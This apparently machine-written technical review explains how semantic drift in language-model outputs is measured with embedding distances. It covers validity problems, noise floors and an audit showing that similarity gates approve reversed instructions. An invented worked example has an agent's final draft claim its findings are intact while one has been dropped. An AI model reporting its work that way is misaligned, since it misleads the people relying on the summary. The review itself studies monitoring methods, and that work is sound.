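# Measuring semantic drift in language-model outputs with embeddings

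## Semantic drift, embeddings and the quantities measured

In research on language models, semantic drift means a change in the content of a model's outputs over a conversation, a task or a period of months. To measure it, researchers usually use a second model to turn each output into a vector (a list of numbers), then compute the distances between the vectors. They treat these distances as signs of how fast the outputs change, whether they stay on a goal, whether they settle, and how much repeated runs differ.

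Linguists first used the term "semantic drift" for words that change meaning over decades, and the method of measuring it with embeddings also comes from their field. *Broadcast* once meant scattering seed and came to mean transmitting a signal. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) gave every word one vector per decade, computed from the words that appeared around it in that decade's texts. They called the distance between a word's vectors in two decades its "semantic displacement", and used the distance between its vectors in consecutive decades as its rate of change. Vectors from separate training runs do not share axes, so they had to rotate each decade's set to match the next. Studies of language-model outputs avoid that step by putting every output through the same embedding model.

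### From a text to a vector

The encoder is the model that produces the vector, which is called the text's embedding. It is usually not the model whose outputs are being studied. The encoder is meant to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, which requires special training.

A common choice of encoder is Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which builds on BERT, an earlier language network. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector for each. Sentence-BERT averages these into a single vector, which has the same length for any text. Without further training, averaged BERT outputs reached a mean rank correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings on a set of standard tests of sentence similarity, which is worse than averaging older, fixed word vectors (0.61). Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained the network further on pairs of sentences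 labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The same network processes both sentences, a small classifier predicts the label from the two vectors and their difference, and training adjusts the network to reduce the classifier's errors. This raised the mean correlation to 0.75, still some way from matching human judgment. The tests also used short texts, whereas studies of drift often embed whole replies.

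One popular version returns 384 numbers per text. No single number has a meaning anyone can read off, so all the information lies in comparisons between vectors. Three formulas do most of the work. For embeddings u and v:

- cosine similarity: cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)
- cosine distance: 1 − cos(u, v)
- Euclidean distance: ‖u − v‖, the ordinary straight-line distance

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), u · v = 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the cosine distance is 0.04. The Euclidean distance is √2, about 1.41. Doubling v to (8, 6) doesn't change the angle between the vectors or the cosine distance, but it raises the Euclidean distance to about 5.39. When an encoder scales all its vectors to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the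 cosine distance, so the two measures rank pairs of texts identically.

Cosine distance can detect similarity that word-matching would miss. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) uses it to test whether two models in conversation produce increasingly similar content even where the wording differs. But its scale varies between papers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, divide it by two, which turns the 0.04 above into 0.02. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, instead converts cosine similarity using a curve fitted to human ratings. Readers therefore need to know both the formula and the encoder to interpret a reported drift of 0.2.

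### What counts as time

The ordered embeddings of a model's outputs in one run form a trajectory. Researchers use the word "time" for several different orderings.

- **Conversation turns.** Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and embedded each reply.
- **Revision cycles.** Sahoo and colleagues had a model rework its own answer for up to 20 cycles, and Tacheny ran a rewriting loop for 50.
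- **Reasoning steps.** Here the trajectory lies inside a single answer. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) goes down to single tokens: it embeds a text's opening words, then the same words plus one more, and so on to the end.
- **Network layers.** A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector, the hidden state. The order is depth within the model, and the vectors come from the model itself, with no separate encoder.
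- **Model versions.** Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The response embeddings showed gradual drift and also abrupt steps, one of which matched a change in the released version of GPT-4o.

When outputs from different dates are compared, differences may come from changes in the news as well as changes in the model. Cen and colleagues therefore separated questions whose answers should stay the same from questions that events could affect. The same model name can also refer to different versions over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored the probabilities that commercial services assign to output tokens, and detected three changes between August and October 2025 at one service that kept the same model name throughout.

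When the same prompt is sampled repeatedly, the answers often vary, but their order doesn't matter as it does for the turns of a conversation, where it defines the trajectory. The literature uses "drift" for both variation across repeats and change over a conversation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, calls the variation across repeats "baseline behavioural drift" and reserves "behavioural drift" for progressive change. Even with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini was about 24% of the number of runs. Nicholson compared words, not embeddings, so harmless rephrasing counts fully as variation.

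Variation of this kind sets a noise floor, the distance measured when nothing relevant has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also checked how often a single version's answer changed when the same question was repeated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference between versions is evidence of an update only if it exceeds the variation within a single version on the same questions.

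### Four quantities on one run

Suppose an agent receives an instruction to shorten a report on a trial of free school meals without losing its findings. The three findings are that attendance rose, costs rose by 8%, and nothing changed at one school. The agent writes four drafts. The embeddings in this example are invented, and each has two numbers instead of 384 to make the arithmetic easy to follow. All have length 1. The instruction is the anchor, the fixed text with which outputs are compared, and its embedding is (0.34, 0.94).

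| Draft | Content | Embedding | Step distance | Displacement | Similarity to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lightly trimmed, three findings | (1.00, 0.00) | – | – | 0.34 |
| 2 | Shorter, three findings | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Much shorter, three findings, opens by announcing that it is a condensed version | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 4 | A few lines, mostly assurances that the text is now short and its findings intact; the school with no change has vanished | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

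Step distance, or local drift, is the cosine distance from one output to the next. Displacement, or global drift, is the cosine distance from the first output to the current one. Similarity to the goal is the cosine similarity between the current output and the anchor.

The step distances show no sudden change, while the displacement suggests that the agent has moved far from its first draft. Similarity to the goal is highest for the fourth draft, the one that fails, because that draft repeats the instruction's vocabulary. Displacement is no better as a warning, since a properly shortened report would also move away from its first draft.

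Measuring the fourth quantity, spread, requires more samples. Suppose the experimenter gives the agent the third draft and the same instruction three times, and the three resulting drafts lie at cosine distances of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.010 from one another. The spread is the mean of these distances, about 0.005. This is tiny, so the agent is very consistent, but if all three drafts omit the same school, it is consistently wrong. (Measuring error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance across samples rather than from a consistent mistake, also requires a correct answer for comparison.) Ko and Geiping instead average the squared Euclidean distance of each point from the group's mean, which would give 0.003 here. They also apply this formula to the final replies of debates on different topics, so their figure includes variety between topics and is not a measure of rerun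 noise.

Part of the gap between steps and displacement comes from using cosine distance, which grows roughly with the square of a small angle and so makes small steps look very small. The three cosine steps add up to only 0.18, while the displacement is 0.50. Euclidean steps can never add up to less than the displacement, and here they sum to 1.04 for a displacement of 1.00. Calculations of total path length should therefore use Euclidean distance, as *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) does.

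The same pattern appears in real runs. Tacheny had a model repeatedly rewrite one sentence to sound more fluent while keeping its meaning. Similarity between consecutive versions stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, while similarity to the original settled near 0.75. *HawkesLLM* (2026) simulated cascading texts by language-model agents. Global drift averaged 0.450 and local drift 0.185, and global drift exceeded local drift in every run.

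These figures share names but do not all measure the same quantity. Tacheny's "local drift" is a similarity, so a high value means little change. *HawkesLLM* measures local drift against a weighted memory of earlier texts, not just the preceding one, and global drift against the seed text. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, "global drift" is the distance from an unfinished text to the finished one, so it should shrink as the text nears completion.

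### Construct validity

The school-meals run raises the question of what any of these numbers measure. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) takes the idea from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. A perfectly repeatable test can still lack validity. For example, a vocabulary quiz presented as an intelligence test may give the same score every time but mostly measure schooling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

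A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and it should not merely follow measures of something else (discriminant validity). Cao and colleagues offer some evidence of discriminant validity. They matched 412 human authors, each with at least five years of writing, to language-model texts on the same topics and of the same lengths, and summed the year-to-year distances. With Sentence-BERT embeddings, the human's writing moved further than the model's in 75% to 85% of pairs. With vectors built from word frequencies, it moved further in only 20% to 33%. So the embedding distances did not simply reflect new vocabulary, but this result does not show what they did reflect.

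A more direct check is to test the measure on cases where the answer is known. Hamilton and colleagues tested theirs on 28 documented shifts in word meaning, and on the largest English collection their best method got the direction of every shift right. It did less well at finding the words that had changed most over the twentieth century, as only seven of its top ten were genuine shifts. *Romance* made the list because some scanned novels had advertisements on their covers. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, treats the general "laws" derived from such distances as still in dispute.

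Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026), in *Beyond frequency measures*, got a worse result with scientific terms. A term's cosine distance between two periods had almost no correlation with expert judgments of whether its meaning had changed (−0.02 in astrophysics, 0.02 in speech and language processing). The expert labels were not very reliable, since a second expert agreed only moderately with the first, and the study tested single terms rather than whole outputs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a distance called "semantic" tracks meaning.

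Whether an embedding distance is valid also depends on the claim it is used to support. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) measured how far a model's written explanation of its code moved as the experimenters altered the prompt, first masking the function's name and then adding jargon. More than half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more still came with code that passed the original tests. The distance is therefore a poor measure of change in what the code does, though it may be an adequate measure of change in the explanation.

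Claims about goals require even more evidence. Goal drift is a change in which goal an agent's actions serve, regardless of what its text looks like. The heaviest component of Sahoo and colleagues' composite Goal Drift Index, with a weight of 0.38, is half the cosine distance between the first response and the current one. They fitted the weights to human judgments of drift, which counts in the index's favor, but they used only 18 tasks. On the school-meals run, that component would rise from 0.03 at the second draft to 0.25 at the fourth, but a fourth draft that kept all three findings could score just as high.

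## Whether embedding distance measures a change in meaning

Step distance, displacement, similarity to a goal and spread all assume that the distance between two texts' embeddings grows with the difference in their meanings. This assumption can fail because the distance responds to differences other than meaning, such as a change of tone. It can also fail because nobody has calibrated the scale, so a distance of 0.2 might reflect a large change or an ordinary fluctuation.

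### Reversed instructions and faithful paraphrases

Many frameworks for building AI agents already rely on embedding distance to measure a change in meaning. They contain a gate that embeds two texts, computes their cosine similarity and compares it with a fixed cut-off. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited these gates as measuring instruments. A keyword search found 36 candidates, of which Frias opened 11. Nine of those were gates of this kind, with cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95. The table gives some of the published cut-offs. LlamaIndex and LangChain are software libraries for building applications on language models.

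| Component | Cut-off (cosine similarity) | What the gate decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production system | 0.60 | Whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction |
| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | Whether an answer is correct |
| Semantic cache | 0.80 | Whether to reuse a stored answer |
| A vendor's drift alarm | 0.85 | Whether a text has drifted meaningfully |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | Whether a document repeats another |

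A rewrite with a similarity of 0.7 would pass the drift guard and set off the vendor's alarm.

The problem arises because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. One of the audit's items began as "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing the first word to "Administer" reverses the instruction, yet the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. Jaccard overlap, a standard measure of shared wording, is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Swapping that one word leaves 10 shared words out of 12, an overlap of 0.83. A faithful paraphrase such as "Anyone complaining of a tight chest should not receive the trial medication" shares only "the" and "chest" with the original, an overlap of about 0.10. In Frias's texts, overlap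 with the original averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

To separate wording from meaning, Frias used a language model to generate variants of 20 anchor sentences, ten about whether two hypotheses are the same and ten about whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each anchor has four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and similar or different wording. Frias embedded the 80 anchor-variant pairs with seven encoders, two of them in two settings each, for nine configurations.

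The audit reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful variant is more similar to its anchor than a randomly chosen reversed variant is to its own. An AUROC of 1 means the faithful variant always scores higher, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the reversed variant always scores higher. Nine configurations and two tasks give 18 results for each comparison.

| Comparison | AUROC |
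|---|---|
| Reversals in similar words against agreements in different words | 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in all |
| Same against opposite decision, wording overlap held constant | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Reversal against paraphrase, both with overlap of about 0.72, two strongest encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Similar against different wording, decision held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The top row is the situation a drift monitor would normally meet, and there the score points the wrong way almost every time. With wording held constant, the better encoders do place reversals further away than paraphrases. So their embeddings carry some information about the reversal, and differences in wording swamp it. (The near-perfect bottom row partly reflects how far apart Frias set the two levels of overlap. With a narrower gap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.)

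Frias twice mistook an effect of wording for an effect of meaning. In an early comparison, reversing a text's meaning moved its embedding less than restating the text did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When the reversals and restatements were matched for word overlap, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Frias tested five cut-offs used in practice, from 0.30 to 0.95, on every configuration and task, and no single one worked well. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on faithful and reversed texts) was 0.525 and the best was 0.700, where guessing gives 0.5. The best cut-offs for similarly worded and differently worded texts differed by 0.11 to 0.56, and a gate cannot detect which kind it has received. At their default settings, the answer evaluator accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, and the redundancy filter discarded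 20% to 90% of documents that disagreed with the first document.

The production drift guard passed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, as well as all 15 faithful ones. The similarities for the changed rewrites ran from 0.832 to 0.9997, far above the guard's cut-off of 0.60. A stricter cut-off would have helped very little, since even one tuned on the test texts reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.573 on one set of texts and 0.550 on the other. AUROC was near chance for negation, the change usually blamed for such failures (0.43 and 0.44 on the two sets). It was much lower for weakening "must" to "should" (0.000 and 0.125) and for changing a quantity or unit (0.160 and 0.067).

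The audit is small, with ten pairs per cell labelled by one person, and no other group has repeated it. The texts are short software and clinical instructions, so the error rates may not carry over to whole replies. Another study supports the main effect, though. Frias cites a 2019 study of biomedical sentences by Blagec and colleagues, in which negated sentences and antonyms had average similarities of 0.93 to 0.999 on every model tested, higher than pairs that really were similar.

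### Why one changed word moves an embedding so little

For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product, a sum with one term per axis. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) rotate and rescale embeddings to make individual axes interpretable. They then read each term in the sum as the meaning that two texts share along that axis.

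Reversing a claim can lower similarity less than paraphrasing the text does. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 axes each contribute 0.01 to a text's similarity to itself, for a total of 1. A reversal that flips the sign on one axis changes its contribution to −0.01, and the similarity falls to 0.98. A paraphrase that leaves every claim intact but halves the contribution on 20 axes, because those axes respond to vocabulary and tone, lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.90. Real embeddings are less even. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that a few large entries dominate their transformed vectors, so a reversal on a heavily weighted axis would lower the similarity more. How heavily an encoder weights negation depends on its training, which is presumably why the encoders in the audit differed so much.

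Length also dilutes the effect of an edit. Encoders like Sentence-BERT average the vectors of all the tokens in a text. If an edit changes 4 tokens out of 200 and the other 196 vectors stay the same, the average moves by only 2% of the mean change in those four. The same edit in a 20-token text would move the average ten times as far. In practice the other vectors also change slightly, because the encoder computes each token's vector in context.

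In *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel*, Ciziks, Meirelles and Gerosa (2026) embedded functions before and after a patch with UniXcoder, an encoder for program code. The mean similarity was 0.994 when the patch changed one line and 0.982 when it changed more than 100. The distance responds to the size of the edit, as it should, but a one-line change may fix a serious fault or only adjust spacing. They cite Farhad and Dass, who compared vulnerable functions with their patched versions and found similarities near 0.99 for nearly all pairs, whether or not the patch closed a real vulnerability. UniXcoder also reads at most 512 tokens, so a change after that point has no effect on the embedding. This limit matters when measuring drift in long replies.

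### Tone, topic and word choice

Embedding distance understates reversals of meaning, but it can also register a change of style as a change in meaning. In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a message, such as an email or a tweet, and revise it over five further turns. The content was supposed to stay the same while the tone became more formal or more casual. Across 492 conversations, the mean Sentence-BERT similarity between the first and last versions was 0.852. The mean for each type of message ranged from 0.774 for quotes and good wishes to 0.912 for business emails, and the lowest similarity in any single conversation was 0.442.

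A similarity of 0.852 is a distance of 0.148, just under the 0.15 that the vendor in Frias's survey treats as meaningful drift. It is also nearly four times the distance between withholding a drug and administering it. These figures come from different encoders, so the comparison is rough, but a monitor of meaning needs withholding and administering to be the more distant pair.

Some of the 0.148 is probably real change in meaning. One of the dataset's sample conversations asks for a shorter text and then for a nature metaphor, and both requests can alter content. Kotalawala and colleagues read the high similarity as evidence that the revisions preserved meaning. Human annotators rated the conversations on seven criteria, including coherence and accuracy of tone, but none directly measured whether the meaning had stayed the same, so the claim depends on the similarity measure whose validity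 is in question.

A shared topic brings the embeddings of two texts closer together even when the texts make different points. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) asked experts to arrange sets of 20 policy statements on a canvas, with similar statements close together. They then took statements in threes and checked whether 32 embedding models agreed with the experts about which of two was closer to the third. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best models' agreement with the experts was 0.16 to 0.27 lower than the experts' agreement with each other, depending on the dataset.

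The clearest errors came from similarities in vocabulary and topic. Experts placed a complaint about heavy central regulation of Danish municipalities next to a complaint that revising the Budget Law takes too long, because that law is a form of central regulation. The best model placed the first complaint closer to a statement about social inequality. But measures based only on shared words or letter sequences did worse than most embedding models, so the embeddings capture something beyond surface overlap. Each panel had only six experts, chosen because they shared a way of reading the material, and outsiders might have agreed with the model more often.

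Even a word's frequency affects the measured distance. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) fitted a regression to 2,710 comparisons between uses of words with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a fall of about 0.01 in cosine similarity, which adds up to about 0.1 for a word a thousand times more common. Using the same form of the word was associated with a rise of 0.056.

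### Whether cosine similarity is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that the cosine between two learned vectors may have no fixed value. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for a family of recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* These systems learn one vector per user and one per item, and use the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector to predict how much the user will like the item. Training therefore constrains these dot products, while researchers compute the cosine between two items afterwards.

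Two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the embedding (2, 4). The predictions are 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 − 4 = −2, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2/3, 4). The predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the items rises to 8/10 = 0.8. If we instead divide the items' first entries by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the predictions again stay the same, but the cosine is −0.8. The training data doesn't favor any of these cosines over the others.

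The result depends on how training penalizes large values. When the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, as is common, any such rescaling is allowed. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a solution in which every item has zero similarity to every other item. When the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, but it is still unclear whether they are the most meaningful ones. Steck and colleagues offered no proof for deep networks, which include all modern text encoders, but they expected similar or larger problems because these networks combine several penalties whose effects on scale are hard to trace.

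*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that cosine similarity is sound and that the training is at fault. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching one axis would generally break that rule, so the arbitrary solutions are no longer available. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't fix the problem, because their directions are already distorted.

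Bouhsine's proof has a gap. If we scale the two items above to length 1, then multiply their squared first entries by 1.5 and their squared second entries by 0.5, both lengths stay at 1 but the cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. This counterexample works only if every item satisfies the same equation, which is very unlikely in a large and varied collection, so Bouhsine's argument holds in practice.

It isn't clear how many encoders Steck and colleagues' criticism applies to. Bouhsine says that sentence-transformers, the family descended from Sentence-BERT, normalize their vectors during training. But the original Sentence-BERT was trained with a classifier that received unnormalized vectors, and the classifier's weights could absorb a rescaling of the axes, as Steck and colleagues describe. Researchers therefore need to check how their encoder was trained, or repeat the analysis with a second one.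 Settling this dispute wouldn't affect Frias's results, because a well-defined cosine can still respond mainly to wording.

### The gap between identical and unrelated texts

Many encoders produce vectors that crowd into a narrow cone around a shared direction, which is called anisotropy. Cosine similarities between the encoders' vectors therefore fall in only a small part of the range from 0 to 1, and even unrelated texts can score well above 0.

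Suppose every vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all texts, with length 0.954, and an individual part at right angles to it, with length 0.3. Two texts whose individual parts have nothing in common still have a cosine of 0.954² = 0.91, an angle of about 24 degrees. The lowest possible cosine is 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, which occurs when the individual parts point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average vector from every embedding before comparing them removes the common part in this simple case.

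The invented numbers resemble real results. Ciziks and colleagues followed 10,117 functions through successive versions of patches to one part of the Linux kernel. The mean similarity between a function's first and last versions was 0.997, but randomly chosen pairs of unrelated functions also had a mean similarity of 0.910. Replacing a function with an unrelated one would therefore usually have passed the vendor's cut-off of 0.85.

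The headline figure was also flawed because it included functions that weren't edited. In 75.3% of cases the function's text never changed between versions, so its similarity was exactly 1 and gave no information about reviewing. Among the 2,501 functions with a real edit, the mean similarity was 0.990, compared with 0.909 for a matching set of unrelated pairs. The corresponding distances are 0.010 and 0.091, so the mean distance between versions of an edited function was about 11% of the mean distance between unrelated functions. This percentage is more useful than "99% similar", but it still doesn't show whether the edits mattered.

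Anisotropy may not account for all of the 0.910. Functions from the same part of the kernel share a programming language, naming habits and typical tasks, so some of their similarity is genuine. This hardly matters for a drift study, where the relevant quantity is the distance between unrelated texts of the same kind, measured with the same encoder.

Changing the distance formula without changing the embeddings has limited benefit. Ciziks and colleagues cite work by Nikiema and colleagues in which Euclidean distance on the same code embeddings improved discrimination by 24% to 66%. Since Euclidean and cosine distance rank pairs identically when all vectors have length 1, this gain must come from differences in vector length or from the way Euclidean distance spreads out small values. Frias found one system that projected normalized embeddings into a curved space before comparing them, and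 proved that the projection changed no rankings.

### Distances that appear without any change

The scale for embedding distance runs from the noise floor, which is often well above zero, to the distance between unrelated texts.

Many studies compare the mean embedding of an early group of texts with that of a late group. Even when both groups come from the same pool, their means will differ by chance. If each group has n texts and σ² is the average squared distance of a text from the pool's mean, the squared Euclidean distance between the two group means will be about 2σ²/n. With σ² = 0.6, that is 0.12 for groups of 10 and 0.012 for groups of 100. Smaller groups will therefore appear to drift more than larger ones.

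A permutation test estimates how large a distance would arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the texts, splits them into "early" and "late" again, recomputes the distance and repeats this many times. Shuffling changes only the order of the texts. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the embeddings of the early and late texts differ systematically.

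In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared earlier and later comments by people who review code written by AI agents. They split each reviewer's comments into an earlier and a later half, and the mean embeddings of the halves were 0.444 apart on average. When they shuffled the order of each reviewer's comments, the distance was still 0.330, so about three quarters of the raw distance appears even when order plays no part. The remaining 0.114 is statistically significant across 342 reviewers (p < 0.001).

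Yu and colleagues interpret the excess over shuffled comments as a change in personal style, but they also found that the mix of topics shifted over time, which could produce the same effect. Comments written close together probably concern the same piece of code. Shuffling individual comments breaks up these clusters as well as any lasting trend, so part of the excess may come from short-term clustering alone. Shuffling whole blocks of neighboring comments would be a stricter test.

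The signal is also weak for individuals. Only about 60% of reviewers moved further than their own shuffled baseline. The average distance of comments from those of the earliest period rose only from 0.677 to 0.686, which suggests that reviewers moved in different directions. A small neural network given three embedding statistics identified late comments with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.74, but labelling every comment "late" would have scored 0.71.

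Research on word meanings went through a similar correction. Hamilton and colleagues had used embeddings of historical texts to propose two laws: common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones, and words with many senses change faster. *Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman, 2017) tested such laws on texts shuffled at random across decades. No word can have changed meaning between one of these artificial "decades" and the next, so a genuine law should disappear or at least become much weaker.

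Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the reported effects needed substantial revision. The clearest problem was the link between word frequency and change. A rare word has few occurrences, so its vector is a noisier estimate and moves more between any two samples. They argued that word frequency cannot serve as an independent factor with the word representations they analyzed. Drift studies face the same risk when they compare models that write replies of different lengths, or conversations with different numbers of turns.

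### Agreement with human judgments

Embedding distances can still agree quite closely with human judgments when a change in meaning comes with a change in vocabulary.

For *When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines*, Russell (2026) collected 1,032 headlines and snippets about ten unfolding events and grouped them into 37 daily windows. Without seeing any computed scores, two people judged whether the reporting frame had shifted since the previous window, for example from an accident to an attack. After disagreements were settled, 17 windows counted as shifts and 20 did not. AUROC here is how often a window with a shift scores higher than one without.

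| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance from the first window combined with change in key terms | 0.909 |
| Embedding distance from the first window | 0.894 |
| Change in key terms since the previous window | 0.841 |
| Embedding distance from the previous window | 0.797 |

The best-scoring measure multiplies the percentile rank of the embedding distance by the percentile rank of the change in key terms, which is based on Jaccard overlap. It scored 0.909, compared with 0.894 for the embedding distance alone, a difference of only five of the 340 possible pairings of the 17 shifts with the 20 non-shifts. When both were measured against the previous window, word overlap did somewhat better than the embedding, by 15 pairs.

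Distance from the first window predicted the labels better than distance from the previous one, which is odd because the coders were judging change since the previous window. If the 37 windows include each event's opening window, part of the success is automatic, because an opening window is at distance zero from itself and has no earlier frame to shift from. Russell describes the study as a pilot and notes that the number of articles in a window and the mix of sources may affect the embeddings.

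These results fit with the audit of reversals. When a story turns from an accident into an attack, the wording changes along with the meaning, as words like "explosion" and "leak" are replaced by "bomb" and "suspect". But removing "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning while changing only one word. How well an embedding distance tracks meaning therefore depends on the texts as well as the encoder.

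The most favorable evidence comes from Umair and de Ruiter (2026), in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*. They wanted to predict when a listener could respond to a speaker, so they sampled ways the sentence might continue and measured the distances between the samples' embeddings. The continuations were only about 5 to 10 tokens long, so Umair and de Ruiter checked whether embeddings work on such short fragments. Each of 78 test cases had an original continuation, a paraphrase in different words and an unrelated continuation of similar length. For "was a really tough experience", the paraphrase was "was incredibly challenging and difficult" and the unrelated text was "from the main hallway suddenly".

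The original was closer to the paraphrase than to the comparison text in 77 of the 78 cases, with mean similarities of 0.861 and 0.654, so the encoder captured shared meaning despite different wording. This supports Umair and de Ruiter's use of the encoder to tell whether possible continuations converge or scatter. However, the check covered only one of their three encoders and included no reversals of meaning. A reversal such as "was not a tough experience at all" would have been a much harder case than a fragment about a hallway.

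The scale also differs greatly from the kernel study's. Paraphrases here have an average similarity of 0.861, which would be lower than that of a typical unrelated pair in the kernel study.

### Controls for a drift figure

A study should report at least the distance formula, the encoder, the length at which the encoder cuts off text, and two reference distances for texts of the same kind and length. One reference comes from harmless changes, such as paraphrases or repeated answers to the same prompt, and the other from unrelated texts. In Umair and de Ruiter's data, these distances are 0.139 and 0.346, so a drift of 0.20 would lie about 30% of the way from a typical paraphrase to a typical unrelated text. Tacheny's conversion of cosine similarity into a scale based on human ratings is another way to interpret the distances.

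Neither reference would reveal a reversal in meaning. Detecting one requires test pairs that share most of their wording but give different instructions, alongside pairs that give the same instruction in different words. The first kind should include weakened obligations and altered quantities, which the drift guard handled worse than negation. Frias checked the test suites of four framework components and found no such pairs.

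Unchanged outputs need to be analyzed separately. In the kernel study, average similarity between successive versions rose in later rounds of review, as if the code were converging. This was mainly because reviewers left more functions untouched, 79.5% in the first round and up to 95.0% later. Among functions that were edited, similarity barely rose, from 0.9900 in the first round to 0.9912 afterwards. An agent that starts repeating its previous answer word for word would also appear to converge gradually.

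A permutation test also has to shuffle the right units. One of Frias's comparisons has ten anchors, each with one reversal and one paraphrase. Because the texts are paired, labels should be swapped only within pairs, which allows 1,024 arrangements and gives perfect separation a p-value of about 0.002. Shuffling all 20 labels together would allow 184,756 arrangements and lower that p-value to about 0.00001. The turns of a conversation are similarly dependent on one another, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence for drift.

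Finally, any cut-off needs testing on texts written by people other than those who set it. Frias tried to repair the drift guard by making it account for word overlap. Balanced accuracy reached 0.750 on the texts used in development but fell to 0.533 on texts from a separate authoring session. A model trained to detect contradictions, used in place of the guard, did no better on the new texts, with its AUROC falling from 0.831 to 0.533. Faithful rewrites had word overlaps with their originals of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. The repaired guard was fitted to the first authors' way of rephrasing, which the second authors did not share.

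## Rate of change from one output to the next

Calculating a rate of change requires a sequence of texts and a unit of time, whereas a distance compares only two texts. The choice of unit can determine which of two runs appears to change faster.

### Definitions and units of time

Let e₀, e₁, e₂, … be the embeddings of successive outputs, scaled to length 1, and let θₜ be the angle between eₜ₋₁ and eₜ.

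| Quantity | Formula | Role of time |
|---|---|---|
| Step distance | 1 − cos θₜ | None: one value for each pair of consecutive outputs |
| Speed | θₜ divided by the time between the two outputs | Per output, per token or per second |
| Path length | θ₁ + θ₂ + … | No unit of time, but it grows with the number of outputs |
| Turning angle | Angle between the vectors eₜ − eₜ₋₁ and eₜ₊₁ − eₜ | No unit of time, but it needs three consecutive outputs |

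(Speed across a network's layers has the same form, with depth in place of time.)

Most studies count each output as one unit of time. In *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) measured the rate of change in lists made by people, who gave properties of a concept, or named as many animals or swear words as they could in a minute. The paper defines velocity as the difference between consecutive embeddings divided by the time between them. Its datasets had no timestamps, so it sets that time to 1.

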